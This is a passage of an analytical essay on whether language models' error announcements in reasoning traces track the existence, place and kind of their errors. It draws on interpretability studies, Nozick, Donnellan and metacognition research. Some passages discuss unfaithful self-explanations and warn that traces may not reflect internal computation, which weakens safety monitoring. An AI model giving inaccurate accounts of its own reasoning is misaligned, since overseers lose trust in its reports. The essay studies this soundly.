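Noticing inserted text and undoing its effect also depend on different things. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted answers that went against a model's usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of them as foreign, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual answer without mentioning that anything was wrong. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Similarly, different cues may lead a model to mention a planted error and to correct it, which could explain why some corrections are silent.

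### Finding the half of a question that failed

A stated explanation can sometimes be compared directly with the content of a hidden state. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that take two steps, or hops. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman and from Bergman to Sweden. The model answers and then explains its answer. Another model extracts the intermediate name from the explanation, and a decoding method translates the hidden states from the original question into words. If the decoded words include that name, the explanation counts as faithful.

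The same method can suggest which step failed when a model answers wrongly. For three Gemma models, the correct intermediate name was present in the hidden states in 44–47% of wrong answers, which suggests that in those cases the first hop had worked and the second had failed. For Mistral 7B, the figure was 30%. If a model answers "Norway" to the *Persona* question and then says that it had the wrong director in mind, that diagnosis is doubtful if "Ingmar Bergman" can be decoded from its hidden states.

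The reverse inference is weaker, because even when the models answered correctly, the decoder found the right intermediate name only 48–65% of the time. In the other cases, the model may have gone straight from the film to the country, or the decoder may have missed the name. Finding a name also doesn't prove that the model used it. The explanations came after the answers, so the study didn't directly test remarks in the middle of a reasoning trace. Mathematics would be harder to test this way, because an intermediate value such as 80 is less distinctive than a director's name.

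### Revising an answer without any words

Some models do their extended reasoning entirely in hidden states. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) examines one with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Because its training used varying numbers of passes, researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give. Cui and Ye did this across 30 passes for 260 multiple-choice questions.

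In 32% of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three passes, then switched to another and kept it. When asked what starfish are, for example, it first favoured fish, then switched to echinoderms, the correct answer. In 72% of switches, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of switches ended on the right answer. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch. If the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without a switch was about 39%.

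The paper concludes that revising makes the model more accurate, but the comparison doesn't establish this, since questions that prompt a switch may differ from the rest. The model may also switch without noticing an error. Early passes might favour words that resemble the question because that association is quick to compute, and the right answer might take over as more information arrives. Nothing inside the model would then have marked "fish" as a mistake. If a reasoning model changed its answer in this way and then wrote "Wait, I confused the name with the classification", that sentence could describe the change accurately without having helped cause it.

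## Whether a mislocated correction still tracks the error

In the crate problem, the model attributed a wrong product in step 1 to the subtraction in step 2, and still reached 17 bags. It may track its errors but report them badly, or it may not have tracked this error at all, since it couldn't locate it. To decide, we would need to know what the model would have written if the error had been somewhere else, or if there had been no error.

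### Tracking the existence, place and kind of an error

The idea of tracking comes from *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), an abridged chapter of a book that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981. A true belief can be a lucky guess, so Nozick looked for what else knowledge requires. He proposed two further conditions:

- If the belief were false, the person wouldn't hold it.
- If it were true, the person would hold it.

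A true belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth. The second condition covers situations slightly different from the actual one, so a true belief can fail it. In one of Nozick's examples, newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. That person would have believed the denials if they had read them, so the belief is true only by luck.

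Nozick rejected the simpler requirement that the fact help cause the belief. Suppose someone is floating in a tank, unaware of their surroundings, while scientists stimulate their brain to make them believe they are in a tank. The fact helps cause the belief, and the first condition holds, because outside the tank the person wouldn't have the belief. But the scientists could just as easily have produced the opposite belief, so the second condition fails. Similarly, a model that retracts a wrong answer because experimenters steered it towards "incorrect" is right only because the experimenters knew where the error was.

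The full version of Nozick's tracking account also holds the person's method fixed, as *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) explains. In an unprompted diagnosis, the model's method is to continue the trace without outside help, so it doesn't matter what the model would write after a user complained.

It isn't clear that language models have beliefs, but the conditions apply equally well to what a model writes, provided that "would" means "would usually". They can also apply separately to each part of a diagnosis. A model tracks the existence of its errors if it reports an error when its steps contain one and not otherwise. It tracks their location if it names a given step when the error is in that step and not when the error is elsewhere. It tracks their kind if, for example, it reports a wrong product only when it has written one.

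Four versions of the crate trace show the difference. The first three all end in half a bag.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | 5 × 16 = 90 | 90 − 12 = 78 | 78 / 4 = 19.5 |
| Wrong subtraction | 5 × 16 = 80 | 80 − 12 = 78 | 78 / 4 = 19.5 |
| Wrong division | 5 × 16 = 80 | 80 − 12 = 68 | 68 / 4 = 19.5 |
| No error | 5 × 16 = 80 | 80 − 12 = 68 | 68 / 4 = 17 |

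Suppose a model reports an error in the subtraction in each of the first three versions and reports none in the fourth. Its reports track whether there is an error but not where it is. This holds even for the second version, where the diagnosis is correct, because the model reports the subtraction wherever the error is.

Another model might always name the step after the error, so that it names step 2 when the product is wrong and step 3 when the subtraction is wrong. By Nozick's definition, these diagnoses can't track the truth, because they are false. But they vary reliably with the error's location, and anyone who knew the pattern could work out the right step, as you can tell the time from a watch you know is ten minutes slow. Both models write the same sentence after the original trace, so a single mislocated correction can't show whether a model has any information about where its error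 is.

### Why an alarm without a place might be enough

Monitoring doesn't obviously require locating the error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes a common framework with two levels, an object level that does the task and a meta level that receives feedback about it and sends back new commands. The feedback could be simply that the task is going badly, and the command could be simply to start again.

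Restarting can improve accuracy even when the model blames the wrong step. Suppose a system solves 60% of problems on any one attempt and starts again from scratch whenever its first answer is wrong. It will get 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 84% right. A system that blamed a random step before each restart would do equally well, because the restart doesn't use the location of the blamed step.

People have alarms of this kind too. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) describes a subtle unease that people feel when they detect a conflict in their thinking. *The nature of epistemic feelings* (Arango-Muñoz, 2014) distinguishes two parts of such feelings, a positive or negative quality and an object, which is what the feeling is about. A person may be aware of the quality but not the object, as when someone feels anxious without knowing what about. The feeling can still influence what the person does next,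 and a feeling of error prompts them to check the result.

Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz (2016), in *Oops, scratch that! Monitoring one's own errors during mental calculation*, tested how well this feeling matches real errors. Participants saw three numbers, such as 7, 16 and 25, and had at most 2.5 seconds to decide whether the middle one was the mean of the other two. They then had two seconds to say whether they felt they had made an error. Their reports were strongly correlated with their actual errors. Even when they reported no such feeling, they were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The participants never had to say what had gone wrong, and the calculation was so short that there was little to locate. The study therefore supports the idea that people can sense an error without locating it, but it doesn't show how they would explain that feeling.

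On this view, a mislocated correction can rightly signal that there is an error but explain it wrongly. Arango-Muñoz allows for this in another paper, where a feeling about one's own thinking can either guide what one does next or lead to a thought about one's own mental state. A system could choose its next step well and still be wrong about its own state.

### Difficulty, habit and luck

An alarm can also accompany errors without responding to them. Like the signal that Yuan and colleagues probed, it may mostly reflect how hard a problem is. For example, a model might make errors in 800 of 1,000 hard problems and 100 of 1,000 easy ones.

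| | Alarms in traces with an error | Alarms in traces without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 60% | 55% |
| Easy problems | 15% | 10% |
| All problems | 55% | 18% |

Across all the problems, the alarm looks like a good sign of an error, with a gap of 37 points, but the gap within each group is only 5 points. Nozick's first condition requires the comparison within groups, because the most similar situation without the error usually involves the same problem.

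But a signal that responds to difficulty may also respond to errors. In the arithmetic experiment, people's feelings of error also depended on fluency, which is how easily they had solved the problem. *How does metacognition work?* (2016) argues that such feelings generally evaluate a thought's content only indirectly, through features of the process that produced it. It argues that this doesn't make them unreliable, since smooth processing and correct answers often go together. But they don't always, and a model that relied on such a signal would miss errors it made fluently.

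An error announcement that is just a habit of phrasing is easier to rule out. On a long, difficult problem, a model that writes "Wait, I made a mistake" every few hundred words will often be right that it made one, but it would have written the same thing after correct steps.

A successful repair doesn't show that the correction tracked the error either, because the new attempt may have been lucky. Suppose the system with 60% accuracy starts again at random moments instead of after wrong answers, and keeps its latest answer. It still corrects 60% of the wrong answers it abandons, but it also replaces 40% of the right ones with wrong ones, so its accuracy stays at 60%. Someone who looked only at its successful corrections would see it announce mistakes and fix them.

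### A response that would be the same for any error

Even if an alarm passes all these tests, so that the model raises it when there is an error and not otherwise, someone could still deny that it is about the error in step 1. If the model would have written the same words and started over in the same way after a wrong subtraction or division, then nothing in its response singles out the product.

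Traces with two errors illustrate this objection. Suppose a model solving the rectangle problem leaves both 24² = 566 and a faulty final sum in its solution, then writes "I've made a mistake". If it would still have written this with only one of the errors corrected, whichever one that was, then nothing determines which error the statement refers to.

The objection succeeds against the claim that the model tracked this particular error, but not against the weaker claim that it tracked whether its steps contained an error. Similarly, a smoke alarm that makes the same noise for a fire in any room tracks whether there is a fire in the house, but not which room it is in. The two readers of the crate correction could therefore both be right, one about whether there was an error and the other about where it was.

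### Referring to an error while misdescribing it

The stronger claim has a defence in the philosophy of language. People often succeed in talking about something they describe wrongly. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966), a guest at a party sees someone holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the guest has still asked about that man, and someone can answer. Donnellan calls this the referential use of a description. In the attributive use, the speaker means whoever fits the description. For example, the chairman of a teetotallers' union might ask the same question after hearing that someone is drinking a martini at the union's party. If nobody is, he has asked about nobody.

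So "my mistake in step 2" may refer to the mistake in step 1. If the phrase works like the guest's question, it refers to the incorrect product in step 1 but misstates its location. If it works like the chairman's, it concerns whatever mistake is in step 2, and there is none.

Donnellan also describes someone who thinks they see a man with a walking stick in the distance and asks whether he is the professor of history. There may be such a man, a man with an umbrella, a rock, or only a trick of the light. Donnellan thinks the speaker has referred to something in the first three cases, though the question has no proper answer if the thing is a rock. In the last case there is nothing to refer to. Similarly, a diagnosis can misdescribe a real error (the umbrella), as when a wrong product prompts "I counted six crates". It can pick out something that isn't an error (the rock), such as a strange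 but correct number. Or it can refer to nothing (the trick of the light), as when a model writes "Wait, I made a mistake" out of habit after sound steps.

Some philosophers doubt that the guest's words refer to the man at all. Alfred MacKay accepted that such words may tell the audience who is meant but refused to call this reference, an objection Woodfield discusses in *On Referring Referentially*. Saul Kripke distinguished what a speaker refers to from what the words refer to. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that this distinction plays no part in how speakers and hearers understand each other. Either way, a statement that places the error in step 2 is still inaccurate. The defence concerns only whether the model was responding to step 1 when it wrote that statement.

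The defence is harder to apply to a model than it looks. For Donnellan, the speaker's intentions decide how a description works, and the guest can make those intentions clear by pointing at the man. But a description can also fit something the speaker has no connection with. In 1960, "the Republican candidate for president in 1964" already fitted Barry Goldwater, but on Donnellan's account someone who used the phrase then, without any idea who would be nominated, wasn't referring to him. Similarly, "I made a mistake somewhere" fits the wrong product even if nothing in the model connects the words to step 1.

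The connection between a mislocated correction and the actual error could resemble one found in human memory. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it, but they can reject wrong suggestions and recognise the right one. Arango-Muñoz notes that when people feel they have forgotten something, only one specific thing will relieve the feeling. By analogy, a model's announcement of an error is about step 1 if repairing step 1 stops the announcement and nothing else does.

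Experimenters who change 90 to 80 in step 1 also have to correct the later steps, which gives 17 bags. If they leave "90 − 12 = 78" in place, they only move the error to step 2. If the model still announces an error after the full correction, the announcement did not depend on the product. If it no longer does, the announcement depended either on the product or on something that followed from it, such as the half bag.

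Two more versions of the example separate the error from the half bag. If step 1 reads 5 × 16 = 92, the trace contains an error but ends in 20 full bags. If the problem has 14 bad apples instead of 12, correct steps give 80 − 14 = 66 and 66 / 4 = 16.5. The model should then report 16 full bags with two apples left over rather than look for a mistake. A model that announces a mistake at 16.5 bags but not at 20 is responding to half bags. Its announcement is often useful, but it doesn't distinguish an error in the product from any other error that produces a fraction.

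The best evidence for the defence would be what the model changes. Suppose it says the error is in step 2 in both of the first two versions of the trace, but replaces only the product when the product is wrong and only the subtraction when the subtraction is wrong. Its repair would then track the place of the error, and it would be reasonable to say that its words misdescribe an error it has found. This would be hard to see in the short crate trace, because a model that recalculates everything may write "80 − 12 = 68, and 68 / 4 = 17" in either version. Longer traces would distinguish a targeted repair from a full recalculation more clearly, because a targeted repair leaves most steps unchanged.

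### People who give the wrong reason

People can also respond to one thing and credit another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people didn't think of this until Maier, wandering around the room, casually set a cord in motion. They then typically found it within 45 seconds.

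Fewer than a third of the participants mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One, a psychology professor, said the solution came from an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found did not help, before he gave them the real hint. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had played no part.

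This is close to a mislocated correction, because the solvers responded to the real hint but named the wrong one when they explained their behaviour. So a false explanation doesn't show that a person, or presumably a model, failed to respond to the real cause.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that even when people explain their behaviour accurately, they do so by picking a plausible cause that happens to be the real one. Similarly, a model that always blames the hardest-looking multiplication will often be right without detecting the error. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some of the influences people overlooked may have been less important than the reasons people gave, and that their studies don't show that people could never report such influences accurately.

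The analogy fails in one respect, because a model can reread its steps and Maier's solvers had no record of their thinking to inspect. The model can check that 90 − 12 is 78, so if it blames that subtraction, it has misread the text, and its introspection may also have failed.

Rereading one's own words may be closer to self-knowledge than it sounds. The philosopher Carruthers (2011) argues that people know their own thoughts only by interpreting them, with the same mental faculty they use to understand others and some extra evidence, such as their inner speech. He cites experiments in which people write an essay against their own view, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Those who believe they chose freely to write it later report weaker opposition to higher fees, while those who believe they had little choice don't. Carruthers thinks the first group feel bad about having written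 it, choose the answer that relieves the feeling, and sincerely take that answer for their opinion.

One critic replied to Carruthers that people could make such mistakes and still know their own minds better than they know other people's. The same issue arises for models, whose diagnoses might draw on information about their own processing or only on what any reader could see. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a related kind of self-knowledge by asking models to predict how they would act in nine evaluations, on matters such as giving in to pressure or misusing tools. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behaviour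 better, at 0.35.

This comparison would also work for finding errors in a trace, but the figures don't carry over because the models were predicting behaviour. Researchers could give a faulty trace to several other models and ask where the error is. If they pick step 2 as often as the original model does, its choice probably reflects a general idea of where errors occur. If the original model is better than the others at finding its own errors, but no better at finding theirs, it may have information that they lack.

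### The objection to reading traces as thought

All these comparisons with people might be a mistake. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating traces as thoughts. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change in their state of mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues hold that a model has no such state to report and that writing "aha" only adds a token to its input.

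Kambhampati and colleagues draw part of their evidence from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search algorithm solving it, and the path the algorithm found. When the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each described the wrong maze, the trained models solved new mazes about as well as models trained on correct records, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the records may matter more than what they mean.

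The maze experiments show that a trace can help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. They didn't test alarms, so they don't show that a language model's alarms fail to vary with its errors. The point about "aha" also leaves out the model's hidden state before the word. Something in that state made the token likely, and it may well vary with an error in the steps. Yang and Jia's steering experiments found a state that affects whether a model retracts an answer, though it poorly predicted whether the answer was wrong.

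The warning still applies to anyone who trusts a diagnosis because it sounds like a person noticing a mistake. In a study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who saw a trace or its summary became more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) advises against relying on traces for safety monitoring until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computation. A tracking test measures only how the output changes when the error changes, so it can provide evidence about diagnoses without assuming that the words mean what they would mean from a person.

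### Five imagined systems

Verdicts on five invented systems differ depending on the criterion. The last four columns show whether each part of a system's response varies with its errors.

| System | What it does | Alarm varies with existence | Named step varies with place | Description varies with kind | Changes vary with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Writes "Something is wrong" after any error, then carries on | Yes | No | No | No |
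| Random restarter | Writes "Wait, I made a mistake" at random moments and starts again | No | No | No | No |
| Mislocating repairer | Announces every error and replaces the wrong value, but always blames the subtraction in step 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Silent repairer | Replaces the wrong value without comment | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accurate bystander | Names the faulty step but keeps the wrong value | Yes | Yes | No | No |

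Some people would take self-monitoring as a sign of minimal self-awareness, meaning only that a system registers how its own activity is going and adjusts to it. Whether a system qualifies depends partly on what counts as monitoring. Proust (2019) argues that people and some animals can monitor their thinking reliably without representing their mental states as mental states. In an interview with 3:AM, Proust contrasts this with an older view, on which monitoring one's thinking means having thoughts about one's thoughts. Arango-Muñoz, who is sympathetic to Proust's view, holds that infants and some animals can feel uncertain without having the concept of uncertainty, but counts the feeling of error among those that depend on concepts.

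The random restarter shows no sign of self-monitoring on either view, though a transcript selected from its successes could look more impressive than any of the others.

A model that works like a smoke alarm detects its errors but doesn't use that information, so it lacks the control that Proust's kind of monitoring involves. It is also unclear what makes its monitoring self-monitoring. If it raised the same alarm at identical steps written by another model, it would be a general error detector applied to its own output. A person's feeling of error depends partly on how easily their own calculation went, which an observer can't feel. The nearest equivalent in a model would be an alarm that depended on the model's own processing, for example on the probability it had assigned to a token before writing it.

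A model that fixes an error but misidentifies where it occurred does much better. It detects that something is wrong and corrects it, which is enough for monitoring on Proust's view, and its false explanation puts it in roughly the same position as Maier's solvers. On the older view it succeeds only partly, because it correctly represents itself as having made a mistake but misrepresents which one. If it recalculates everything from the question, it has tracked only the existence of an error, but it has still used that information. A mislocated correction can therefore be a sign of minimal self-awareness, provided that the model would not have signaled an error if it had not made one.

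A model that repairs an error without mentioning it seems to be the clearest case of monitoring without self-description, but it could easily be confused with a model that ignores its written steps and answers from the question. The second model would write the same next line if the step had been sound, so it isn't monitoring anything. Only evidence that a model's processing changes when a step is wrong could tell the two apart.

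The accurate bystander gives the best diagnosis of the five but does not act on it. On the older view, it has the strongest claim to self-awareness, because its statements about its own reasoning are true and would have been different if the error had been elsewhere. On Proust's view, it lacks the most important part, the readiness to act on the diagnosis, unless something else prevents it from acting. It has only the first of the two functions that Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive feelings*, attribute to people's feelings about their own thinking, which are to assess how the thinking is going and to prepare the person to act on that assessment.
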